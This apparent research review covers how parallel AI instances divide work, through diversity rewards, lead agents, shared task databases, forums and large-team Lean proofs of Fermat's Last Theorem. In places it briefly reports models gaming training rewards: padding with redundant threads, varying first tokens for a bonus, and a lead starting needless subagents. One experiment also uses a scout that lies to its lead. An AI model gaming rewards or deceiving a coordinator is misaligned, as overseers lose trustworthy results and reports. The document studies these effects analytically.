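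The procedure averages the two bonuses to get R_step, which is at most 2. It then multiplies R_step by the run's advantage, which is how much better or worse the run did than others on the same task. If the advantage is negative, the procedure multiplies it by 2 − R_step instead. A step with the maximum bonus therefore gets double credit in a successful run and no penalty in a failed one. A repetitive step with an R_step of 1.2 gets credit of 1.2 times the run's advantage in a successful run and a penalty of 0.8 times the advantage in a failed one.

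With the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, DPEPO succeeded on 98.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 61.4% of ScienceWorld tasks. The strongest earlier method with full results reached 91.6% and 47.5%. But little of this improvement came from the bonuses. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues had trained the model to imitate example runs that already contained parallel exploration. They also tested the method with parts removed, which shows how much this imitation training achieved alone.

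| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 95.7% | 58.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with no bonus | 97.5% | 60.6% |
| Only the transition bonus | 97.1% | 59.0% |
| Only the action bonus | 97.5% | 59.2% |
| Both bonuses | 98.2% | 61.4% |

Adding both bonuses raised success by less than one percentage point on each benchmark. On ScienceWorld, either bonus alone did worse than no bonus, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing both hurts success more than removing one. The bonuses had a clearer effect on the model's behavior, reducing repeated actions and increasing the share of unique ones. Changing behavior more than success is a common risk with novelty bonuses.

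Parallel exploration itself seems useful. On ALFWorld, DPEPO took 12.3 steps and 45 seconds per task, while GiGPO, a method that explores one environment at a time, took 15.2 steps and 71 seconds. But DPEPO used about twice as many tokens, and it needs an environment the operator can copy.

#### Different first words

Actions in a text game are easy to compare because they are short commands. Comparing lines of mathematical reasoning is harder, since two paths can use different words for the same argument. Qian and colleagues chose a very cheap measure, which checks only whether the paths begin differently. Their method, Diverse Parallel Thinking, scores a response as

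R = r_correct + 0.2 · r_format + 0.1 · r_diversity

The first term is 1 for a correct answer, and the second is 1 if the response uses the format for parallel paths correctly. The diversity term is the share of pairs of paths whose first n tokens differ. In the main experiment there were two paths and n was 1, so a response earned an extra 0.1 if its paths began with different tokens. Qian and colleagues reason that each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, so different openings can lead to different arguments, though they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

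The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and averaged seven accuracy scores from four sets of math problems. When the two paths were generated without access to each other, the diversity bonus raised the average from 49.3% to 51.3%. When the second path was generated with access to the first, the average with the bonus was only 49.3%. A version that instead rewarded paths for having few words in common over their whole length averaged 47.8%, below ordinary GRPO at 48.6%. Such a reward can encourage padding or unusual wording.

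The evidence for this gain is weak. Almost half of the gain comes from one of the seven scores, the share of problems from the 2024 AIME competition that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. That share rose from 37.1% to 43.3%, but elsewhere the same paper gives 40.2% for the same setting. Comparing the first two, three or four tokens also beat having no bonus, with averages between 49.5% and 51.2%, but the averages showed no consistent trend with length. With 256 attempts at each problem from the 2025 competition, the method solved 57.0% of the problems and ordinary GRPO solved 56.0%.

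The text of the paths changed much more than the scores. The distance between paths, measured by word overlap, rose from 0.53–0.58 to 0.89–0.93, where 1 means no words in common. GPT-5-mini also judged their strategies to be more different. In the complex-number problem, the model trained with the bonus gave the correct answer, 7, but the two paths do not explain why. Both dealt with a step that the other model had also got right, and the model trained with the bonus never made the other model's mistake.

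### Choosing between set rewards and novelty bonuses

A set reward favors a different approach only when it helps the set. It needs a way to check answers but no definition of difference. Its main weakness is that many groups of attempts produce no training signal, especially on questions that the model almost never solves. A novelty bonus can supply a signal in those cases, but it may train the wrong behavior.

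GRPO can make this problem worse because it usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers in the correct format, and four of them receive Qian and colleagues' bonus of 0.1. The mean and standard deviation of the bonus are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, just as large as if four answers were correct and four were wrong. On questions that the model cannot solve, a small bonus therefore becomes the entire objective, and the model can earn it just by varying the first words of its answers. Qian and colleagues limit this effect by applying the bonus in only two of every ten training steps. DPEPO avoids it by multiplying the bonus by the run's advantage, which is zero when every run fails, but this means that the bonus also gives no signal on the hardest tasks.

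Orney and colleagues combine the two approaches by rewarding a set of attempts for its average correctness multiplied by its diversity. A language model measures the diversity by grouping attempts that use the same strategy. If every attempt fails, the set receives no reward however varied it is, whereas a diversity bonus added to the correctness score would still reward the variety. A wrong attempt can still receive credit for making a partly successful set more diverse. Orney and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in pass@k on math problems.

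Multiplication does not remove the risk entirely. Suppose diversity is the number of different strategies divided by the number of attempts. Four correct attempts that all use the same strategy score 1 × 1/4. Four attempts that use four different strategies, with only one attempt correct, score 1/4 × 1. The second set earns the same reward even though its three failures may be nonsense.

Walder and Karkhanis made one of the few direct comparisons, testing their set reward against a bonus for entropy, which rewards a model for being less predictable. They tried several bonus sizes and reported the best result. Gemma solved 25% of the training grid puzzles at least once with the entropy bonus, compared with 84% with the set reward on sets of eight. This favors set rewards when a checker is available, though entropy is a crude measure of novelty, and a bonus for different strategies might have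 done better.

### Giving each attempt some weights of its own

Even with an ideal set reward, all attempts are still sampled from the same probabilities. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows five approaches and uses each with equal probability. Five attempts include all five approaches only 3.84% of the time (5!/5⁵), and no other probabilities would raise that figure. On average, the five attempts include about 3.4 different approaches.

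Mahajan and colleagues therefore trained five adapters, small sets of added weights attached to one shared model, and took one attempt from each. They rewarded the five attempts as a set, with no bonus for being different. Because leave-one-out credit is zero whenever two or more attempts succeed, they picked one correct attempt at random and gave it a credit of 1 − m/5, where m is the number of correct attempts. This credit no longer follows pass@5 exactly, but it lets the model learn from every group with both correct and wrong attempts.

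The share of Sudoku puzzles solved by at least one of five attempts rose from 74.2% with one adapter to 80.3% with five. A single adapter five times as large also reached 74.2%, so the gain did not come from the extra weights alone. The adapters also specialized. For 44% of the puzzles, exactly one of the five adapters found the solution, while all five did for only 6%.

Instances with different adapters are no longer exact copies. The adapter works like a label that comes with a rule for using it, since training has already taught each adapter to behave differently. But a team of 1,000 instances split evenly among five adapters would still have 200 copies of each, all drawing from the same probabilities.

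## A lead agent that splits the task and assigns the parts

However varied training makes a model's choices, copies that choose for themselves still draw from the same probabilities. A lead agent avoids this by choosing for them. The operator starts one instance as the lead, and the work then usually goes through a cycle:

1. The lead reads the task and plans how to divide it.
2. It writes a prompt for each subtask and starts a subagent on it.
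3. The subagents work in parallel, each in its own context, and return their results.
4. The lead reads the results. It may start more subagents or give a failed subtask to another one.
5. It combines the results into a single answer.

The subagents don't have to break a tie among themselves, because each one's prompt gives it a different task. In DivvyBench, labels worked well only with a rule for using them, and an assignment supplies both. The lead may still choose a division partly at random, but it draws once for the whole team, whereas sixteen instances drawing separately pick some of the same parts. Several leads started from the same prompt could duplicate each other's work.

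Success now depends on how well the lead splits the task. In the earlier example with sixteen equal bugs, suppose the lead writes sixteen descriptions that cover only ten different bugs, because some describe the same bug in different words. The team then covers ten, slightly fewer than the 10.3 it would average by picking at random. A lead can also leave gaps between subtasks or divide the work into parts that don't fit back together.

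### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes an early commercial example. Claude Opus 4 was the lead, and instances of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, did the searching. At first the lead gave short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated current supply chains.

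More detailed instructions reduced this duplication, though Anthropic gives no figure. Willison (2025), in a commentary on the article, quotes its list of what each subagent needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The boundaries matter most for preventing duplication, because a subagent that has only its own objective can't tell which related questions have been assigned to other subagents.

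Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and let subagents distract each other with updates. Anthropic corrected such errors mainly by changing the prompts. In one published prompt, it tells the lead to start with about three subagents unless the question is straightforward.

On Anthropic's internal test, the system outperformed a single instance of Opus 4 by 90.2%. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This task divides easily by company, and the single instance failed at it because it searched slowly, one step at a time. But the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than from the division of labor.

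### Training a lead with reinforcement learning

Anthropic improved its lead agent mainly through prompts, but a developer can also train the lead directly. The most detailed public account of this is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In its system, the lead creates subagents, and training updates only the lead. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers like results from any other tool.

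Keeping the subagents fixed avoids the problem of dividing credit among them, which is hard because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which subagents did well. The procedure only has to score the lead's decisions. The drawback is that the subagents can't learn to work better with the lead.

The lead's reward is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the lead for creating subagents. Without it, training can get stuck in what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the lead does everything itself. This can happen because a lead that is still bad at dividing work scores lower than one that works alone, and so never gets enough practice to improve.

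A lead rewarded for the number of subagents can start many of them without meaningfully dividing the task, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The term r_finish counters this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The lead could still earn this reward by adding needless, easy subtasks. Moonshot therefore gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

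Moonshot also limits how long the team may take, measured in critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

Here t is a stage of the work, S_main(t) is the number of steps the lead takes in that stage, and S_sub,i(t) is the number that subagent i takes. Among the subagents, only the slowest in each stage counts. Suppose the lead takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 10 and 40 steps. The team takes 61 steps in total but only 41 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two of 20 steps reduces the critical steps to 21, while adding more short subtasks leaves them unchanged.

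None of these terms measures duplication directly. Two subagents that run the same search both count as subagents and both finish, and the second adds no critical steps if it is no slower than the first. Duplication lowers the reward only if the repeated search takes the place of a useful one and so makes the final result worse.

The training tasks also encourage dividing the work. They include searching many independent sources and downloading many files, which a single agent can hardly finish within its step limit. The prompts never tell the lead agent to use subagents.

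| Test | Kimi K2.5 alone | Kimi K2.5 with subagents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from many sources) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test for teams | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The improvement on BrowseComp looks smaller against a better baseline. A single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9, so most of the 17.8-point gain was possible without a team. Moonshot designed the third test to reward dividing work. The clearest benefit is speed. On WideSearch, the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its advantage grew with the target score.

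The report's main text does not give the values of λ₁ and λ₂ or the schedule for reducing them. It also does not show the effect of training without one of the terms, or how much better the trained lead is than an untrained one. The reasons for including each term are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each term contributes.

Moonshot's next version, Kimi K2.6, raised the maximum from 100 subagents to 300, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works. Moonshot has not disclosed how the training changed. Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained lead. According to the survey, work on another method, ParaManager, directly studies rewards and the lead's decisions but offers only indirect evidence on how to assign credit. Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly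 trains a lead to decide when to stop. That decision also affects duplication, because a lead that continues after the useful subtasks have run out can only assign work that adds little.

#### Threads within one model

ThreadWeaver and Parason apply the same idea on a smaller scale, training a model to split its own reasoning into threads that run in parallel. ThreadWeaver adds a reward for speed but caps it. A cap is useful because some measures of speed also reward redundant threads. Suppose the reward is the share of tokens outside the longest thread. A model that writes one thread of 1,000 tokens gets 0. If it adds a second thread that copies the first, it gets 0.5, although the answer arrives no sooner.

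With a cap, the model gains nothing from adding threads once it reaches the maximum, but before that it can still earn some reward for redundant ones. Moonshot's critical steps metric avoids this flaw because it measures the length of the longest branch, which a redundant branch does not shorten.

### How well models lead

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as leads on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The lead could not use tools or answer on its own. It had to create subagents from a pool of six cheaper models and choose a role, a model, tools and a prompt for each. The table compares the scores of two leads with the best score that any model in the pool achieved alone.

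| Task | GPT-5.4 as lead | Kimi K2.5 as lead | Best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard math problems | 83.0 | 57.1 | 31.6 |
| Downloading the right files | 87.8 | 36.5 | 45.7 |
| Questions about many documents | 48.8 | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Reviewing research papers | 77.2 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Finding the cause of a software failure | 10.0 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Treasure hunt | 10.3 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Writing long texts | 48.2 | 40.7 | 33.4 |
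| Collecting facts from the web | 38.7 | 12.1 | 8.1 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8, ninth of the ten, even though Moonshot had trained it to lead. SwarmBench's rules differ from Moonshot's, so Kimi's training may not have carried over. Stronger models have since appeared and may score higher.

The treasure hunt was among the hardest tasks. The lead stayed at a base on a mostly hidden map. It sent scouts to find keys and open chests, and carriers to bring the chests back. It had to keep changing its assignments as the scouts revealed more of the map. Even GPT-5.4's teams brought back only about a tenth of the treasure by value.

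The comparison with single models overstates the value of dividing the work, because GPT-5.4 is stronger than the models in the pool and may have solved part of the task in the prompts it wrote for them. Gao and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 either led a team or worked alone with the same budget. The team did better on three of four tasks, including long texts (40.5 against 31.3). But it could also use five other models, so the test does not isolate the effect of dividing the work.

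Another comparison tested dividing the task against deliberately duplicating it. When every model in the pool answered the whole question and the models then voted, they scored lower than GPT-5.4's teams on all four tasks compared. On collecting facts from the web, voting scored 26.7 and the team scored 38.7.

#### Where leads fail

Gao and colleagues had a language model grade how well each lead split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. The model's grades agreed fairly well with a human's. Combining results was the weakest skill overall, especially among the weaker leads. A lead can divide a search perfectly and still lose much of the benefit if it ignores a report or accepts one of two conflicting reports without comparing the evidence.

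The grading instructions also listed forms of duplication as faults, such as giving one subproblem several labels or starting subagents with overlapping responsibilities. The researchers did not count how often each fault occurred, so the scores do not measure how much work the leads duplicated.

Running more subagents at once did not always save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues calculated the saving by dividing the total time of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time. This measure has the same flaw as the speed reward in the thread example, because two subagents that run the same ten-minute search at the same time appear to halve the time needed.

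Gao and colleagues improved lead agents by adding written advice to their prompts. The advice summarized earlier runs as workflows, short tips and notes on what each model in the pool did well. GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on long texts. The advice came from runs on the same benchmark, which may have inflated the gains. It also did not always help on other tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as lead, advice from the document task lowered the score on collecting facts from 19.1 to 11.4. The notes on individual models helped most, but they would be of little use to a lead whose subagents are all copies of one model.

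### When naming a leader changes little

Anthropic had groups of up to 80 instances spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. In one prompt, it told the instances to form teams and work together. In another, it specified the kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third, it made one instance the CEO and told the others to take assignments from that instance. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible.

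Broad roles leave much of the duplication problem unsolved. If 80 instances divide evenly into five teams, the sixteen instances in each team still have to choose among the same tasks. A CEO instance could assign those tasks, but only if it can plan a game whose parts fit together, and being made CEO doesn't give it that ability. A proof is easier to divide because it breaks into statements that a program can check separately, as in the 1,000-instance proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

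The choice of model made much more difference than the prompt. Anthropic counted how many pull requests, or proposed changes to the shared code, the instances merged. In groups of 80 instances, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged only a small share, often because the changes conflicted. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each instance kept to its own files. This avoided conflicts but meant the instances hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes.

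### The costs of relying on one lead

A lead is a single point of failure. Suppose a model misreads a task 10% of the time. If the lead misreads it, every subagent works on the wrong thing, so the team fails 10% of the time. If five instances each read the task independently, all five misread it only once in 100,000 attempts. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real difference is smaller, but using a lead removes whatever independence the copies have.

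The lead's context also limits the size of the team. In Anthropic's research system the limit is 200,000 tokens, which 200 reports of 1,000 tokens each would fill. Anthropic's lead saved its plan to a separate memory to avoid losing it when the context overflowed. Moonshot's subagents return only what is relevant to their subtask, which saves space, but the lead never sees a clue whose importance the subagent missed. Larger contexts ease the problem, and *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with a context of a million tokens.

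A lead that sees only reports can also act on false ones. Anthropic had one instance make decisions based on reports from four simulated scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The instance could detect the lies only because the scouts' reports overlapped. A lead that removes all overlap between subtasks saves work but can no longer find errors this way.

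Gathering all the evidence in one place can still improve a decision. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four instances chose between two options, and each instance held facts that the others lacked. For most models, the groups picked the better option only 17 to 36% of the time after discussion, though groups of Mythos 5 picked it about 85% of the time. A single instance with all the facts was right nearly every time. A lead agent can come close to that accuracy if its subagents report the relevant facts as well as their conclusions.

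Finally, a lead can't assign an option it hasn't thought of. If it lists only eight of the sixteen equal bugs, sixteen instances that follow its plan cover at most eight, fewer than they would cover on average if each picked at random from all sixteen. Subagents can report new options they find, but only if their instructions allow them to look beyond the subtask.

Fixed assignments can miss a lot. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, people rather than a lead agent told separate instances of Mythos Preview where to look, and those instances found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A group of instances that shared a forum and chose where to search found 266 using 27 million, about three times as many per token. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories where the separate instances had been told to focus. Inside those directories, the two methods found about the same number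 of flaws per token, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. An operator may therefore do better to assign most of the instances and leave a few free to search elsewhere.

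## Different starting points, task claims and markets

Instances can also divide work among themselves if the operator gives each one a slightly different starting point, or gives all of them a place to record what they are doing. These designs need little direction once the work begins, so they suit problems whose useful subtasks nobody can list in advance.

### Different starting points

Anthropic's nine automated alignment researchers, all instances of Claude Opus 4.6, provide a direct test. Their task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

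score = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

The researchers ran two teams of nine instances. A person gave each instance in one team a different research direction, and the other team got no directions. The instances could post findings to a forum and exchange code. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers' description of the directions as "very ambiguous and short". Anthropic mentions one that suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another that suggested giving some training examples more weight than others.

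| Who did the research | Final score |
| --- | --- |
| Two people, who spent seven days on four earlier methods | 0.23 |
| Nine instances without directions | Just under 0.69 |
| Nine instances with different directions | 0.97 |

The team with directions took five days and 800 instance-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. It also improved faster than the other team.

To measure how varied the work was, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the entropy of the team's choices at each step:

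H = −Σ_m p_m · log₂ p_m

Here p_m is the share of instances working on family m at that moment. The entropy is 3.17 bits if nine instances work on nine different families, 1.45 if six work on self-training and the other three each work on a different family, and 0 if all nine work on the same family. Without directions, the instances quickly crowded onto a few families, especially self-training. Giving them different directions prevented this, even though each direction was only a hint and the instances could read each other's findings.

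There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference in scores may be luck. People also chose the directions, so the better team had some human knowledge about where to look as well as more variety. A third team with nine randomly chosen directions would separate the two effects. The 0.97 score does not carry over well to other settings. The winning method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, and one of the team's top methods brought no significant improvement in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.

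More detailed guidance made the instances perform worse. In one version, they had to follow a fixed sequence: propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, run the full training and analyze the results. As a result, they started compute-heavy training runs before checking whether an idea's main assumption was true. Instances without a prescribed workflow first designed experiments that needed little compute.

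Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, which led to much slower progress. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, so the crowding moved from the instances' choices to the list. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the problem but did not remove it. Many ideas also sounded good but failed in practice, and instances committed to them wasted computation they would otherwise have redirected. These results come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale. They suggest that an operator should vary where instances start and let them choose their own methods.

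### Claiming tasks in a shared record

Different starting points make two instances less likely to choose the same task, but a claim can prevent it. Suppose a database has one row for each task, with a field for the owner. To claim task 12, an instance sends a request to write its own number in that field only if the field is empty. The database handles conflicting requests one at a time, so the first succeeds and the second is refused before the instance that sent it has done any work on the task.

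An instance has to check that a task is free and claim it in a single operation. If it first reads that task 12 is free and then writes its own number in a separate step, another instance can read the same row in between, and both will start the task.

Claims work even for exact copies with the same prompt, because a separate database has to put their requests in some order, and that order distinguishes the copies as labels would. If every instance can do every task, the values are known and each instance takes the most valuable free task, the team reaches the best assignment, which is worth 15 in the example with options worth 10 and 5.

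In large teams, the wording of a task request affects how many requests the database receives. Suppose 1,000 copies all try to claim the first free task on a list of 1,000, and those that fail all try the next one. The database receives 500,500 requests (1,000 + 999 + … + 1). If each copy asks for any free task instead of naming one, 1,000 requests are enough.

Claims can also go stale. If an instance crashes during a task, its claim stays in the database, and no other instance does that task or anything that depends on it. The usual remedy is to make claims expire unless their owners renew them. A shorter time limit recovers abandoned tasks sooner but makes it more likely that a second instance will start a task while the first is still busy with a long computation. Failures are common enough for the choice of limit to matter. When Martin and colleagues put about 100 instances on one machine,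 they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

A claim that covers too much work leaves other instances idle. For Carlini's sixteen instances, "make the kernel compile" was effectively one task, so a claim on it would have stopped the duplication but left fifteen of them with nothing to do. Suppose a project has four modules that need 10, 2, 2 and 2 hours of work. If instances claim whole modules, the project takes sixteen instances 10 hours, and twelve of them never start. If the same work splits into sixteen independent one-hour tasks, it takes them one hour. When tasks are very small, however, instances spend more time reading the list and combining results, and neighboring tasks are more likely to touch the same files.

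Like a lead's assignments, claims cannot prevent duplication if the list describes one task in two ways.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with a shared graph

Claude's two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem show how such records work in large projects. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but checking it by computer meant rewriting every step in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, which mathematicians expected to take years.

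Claude's first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the instances had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page by the Columbia University group behind the platform that solved the problem. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding automatically generated text.

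*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the obvious method, having instances fill gaps in a shared set of files, breaks down. A change to one lemma forces the computer to recheck every file that depends on it, and instances that edit the same files interfere with each other. Other large projects avoid some of this by having each instance submit its changes for review, but all the changes go through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck.

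Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof and links the statements in a graph. The work goes as follows:

1. An instance posts a statement with a description in ordinary language. Nobody can change the statement after publication.
2. Another instance proves it, disproves it or submits a proof sketch, which derives it from smaller statements that may still lack proofs.
3. The smaller statements join the graph, where any instance can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on.
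4. Lean checks each proof against its statement.

Suppose a sketch shows that a theorem follows from lemmas A and B. One instance can then prove A while another proves B. Neither needs to read the other's proof, because the fixed statements guarantee that the parts will fit. If A is too large for one instance, any instance can split it again, which deals with claims that are too coarse. Instances can also search the descriptions for an existing result before proving it themselves.

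The graph still allows duplication. Prove2Me accepts several proofs of one statement, so two instances can work on the same statement unless something also records who has started on it.

The structure of the graph can be wrong too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that other instances usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an instance reviewing a lemma that another had estimated would take days found that the suggested proof relied on Ribet's theorem. This major result was expected to take months, and the project needed it anyway for the last step of the main proof. An instance that took on the lemma could have repeated one of the largest parts of the project. A list of claims would not have shown the overlap, because the two entries looked unrelated.

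The run began on August 7, 2026, and took 11 days. Dozens of instances wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used about six billion output tokens. Tianyi Peng, who led Prove2Me's development, occasionally set priorities, such as finishing one theorem soon, but the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

The instances proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them, or 97%, so little of the work that reached the graph was useless. The instances could still have repeated a lot of work, because the proof files also contain about 533,000 supporting lemmas that are local to one file, and two instances could prove the same local lemma without noticing.

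Prove2Me can also coordinate instances that belong to different people. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, a result about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. The instances communicated only through the platform and finished in three days.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with 1,000 instances and a database

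In November 2026, Martin and colleagues reported a second proof, for which they used general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me. Each of 1,000 instances had its own sandbox and branch of the code, and submitted finished proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them. A Postgres database held the team's tasks and notes, which any instance could read and change with SQL. The researchers chose SQL because it can handle simultaneous changes from 1,000 instances and because Claude already uses it well.

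The instances used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, although the prompt did not specify how to use it. The researchers imposed only a hierarchy of a lead and its helpers, so the instances divided the work partly by assignment and partly by self-organization. The helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. No researcher steered the work, although the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

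| | First proof | Second proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instances | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me graph | SQL database and code repository |
| Direction | Occasional priorities from a person | One lead instance |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The second team started with a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. Much of the hardest planning, deciding which large pieces the proof needs, was already done. The second team also ran a newer model. Less repeated work could explain the shorter proof and lower token count, but so could the head start and the better model. The comparison does show that a capable model can organize a very large team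 with an ordinary database, at least when the work splits into statements that a computer can check one by one.

### Shared forums

A forum is less structured than a list of claims, because instances can post anything they consider useful. The 45 instances that searched for security flaws had a forum. Anthropic gave them all the same prompt, but they came to specialize in particular types of flaw and built their own tools.

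As the previous section described, this group found far more flaws than separate instances with assigned places to search. It also kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate, which suggests little duplication, since heavy duplication would have slowed it down as the run went on. But the forum may not explain these results, because the group also had a larger token budget and more places to search, and it was no more efficient inside the core directories, where both searches looked. A fair test would give a third set of instances the same freedom and budget but no forum. The choice of model also mattered a lot, since a group of Opus 4.8 instances found 41 flaws, compared with 266 for Mythos Preview.

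The small overlap between the searches helps estimate how much they missed. About half of the group's 266 flaws, or roughly 133, were in the core directories. The separate instances found 21 flaws, 12 of which the group had also found. If the searches were independent and every flaw was equally easy to find, the group found 12/21, or 57%, of the flaws in those directories, which implies a total of about 233. The two searches together found about 142. But some flaws are easier to find, and both searches tend to find those, so the true total is probably higher.

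Communication did not have the same effect in the experiment where over half the instances built ray tracers or compilers, probably because the two tasks reward duplication differently. In the search for flaws, a separate instance had the final say and accepted only new flaws, so a post about a flaw gave the others a reason to look elsewhere. An instance can still build a ray tracer after another has built an impressive one. Sharing a find can lead instances to spread out when the find uses up an option's value, or to converge when it makes the option look more promising.

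#### Groups that settle on what everyone knows

Forums also work badly when the important evidence is in only one instance's context. Anthropic tested groups of four instances on hidden profiles, a type of problem that psychologists use to study group decisions. Each group had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four instances knew favored the worse option, while the facts that made the other option better were divided among them.

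Suppose four instances all know the same two points in favor of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favor of candidate B. Individually, each prefers A by two points to one. If they combine what they know, B wins by four to two. The discussion succeeds only if the instances mention what they alone know and the others give it enough weight.

In most models' groups, this happened so rarely that they chose the better option less often than a coin toss would. Only groups of Mythos 5 usually succeeded. Each model was tested in 400 discussions, so chance cannot explain the difference. Anthropic compares the failure to a known one in human groups, where members either never mention their private facts or stop pressing them once a consensus has formed.

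The same habit would harm a research team. If one instance has seen an experiment fail and the other eight have read only the promising theory behind it, all nine may favor the theory after a discussion. Sharing can make the work less varied, as in the sixteen-box example, and can also lead to worse decisions. An operator could have each instance post its facts before it reads anyone else's opinion, though Anthropic did not test this.

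### How much history an instance should see

Sharing everything can make instances' approaches less varied, but isolated instances cannot build on each other's progress. *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling this trade-off. In CORAL, an earlier system, four instances work in parallel and read a shared memory of each other's successes and failures. According to Virk and colleagues, once one instance finds a better solution, the others tend to drop their own approaches and work on improving that solution.

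The SwarmResearch system restricts what most instances can see. A lead called the Shepherd reads summaries of every attempt and decides which earlier solution each new instance starts from. The instances see only that solution and notes from its direct ancestors. Some, called Explorers, start with an empty context so that earlier attempts don't influence them. Others, called Optimizers, inherit the full conversation of the instance before them and refine its work.

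Virk and colleagues ran both systems on 15 problems with no known best answer, using the same model and a budget of $50 per problem. SwarmResearch did better on ten, CORAL did better on three, and they tied on two. The table shows some of the results, and higher scores are better.

| Problem | CORAL | SwarmResearch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal processing | 0.7403 | 0.7970 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 4,201.7 | 4,366.8 |
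| Graph-coding contest problem (AHC016) | 1,782 | 2,138 |
| Box-stacking contest problem (AHC026) | 2,618 | 1,992 |
| Balancing load in a language model (EPLB) | 0.1467 | 0.1436 |

SwarmResearch changed 3.2 times as many lines of code per attempt as CORAL, which suggests that its instances tried new approaches while CORAL's adjusted old ones. This was a disadvantage on the last two problems, where CORAL gained more from refining a strong solution. Several of the other differences were tiny, and each system ran only once per problem.

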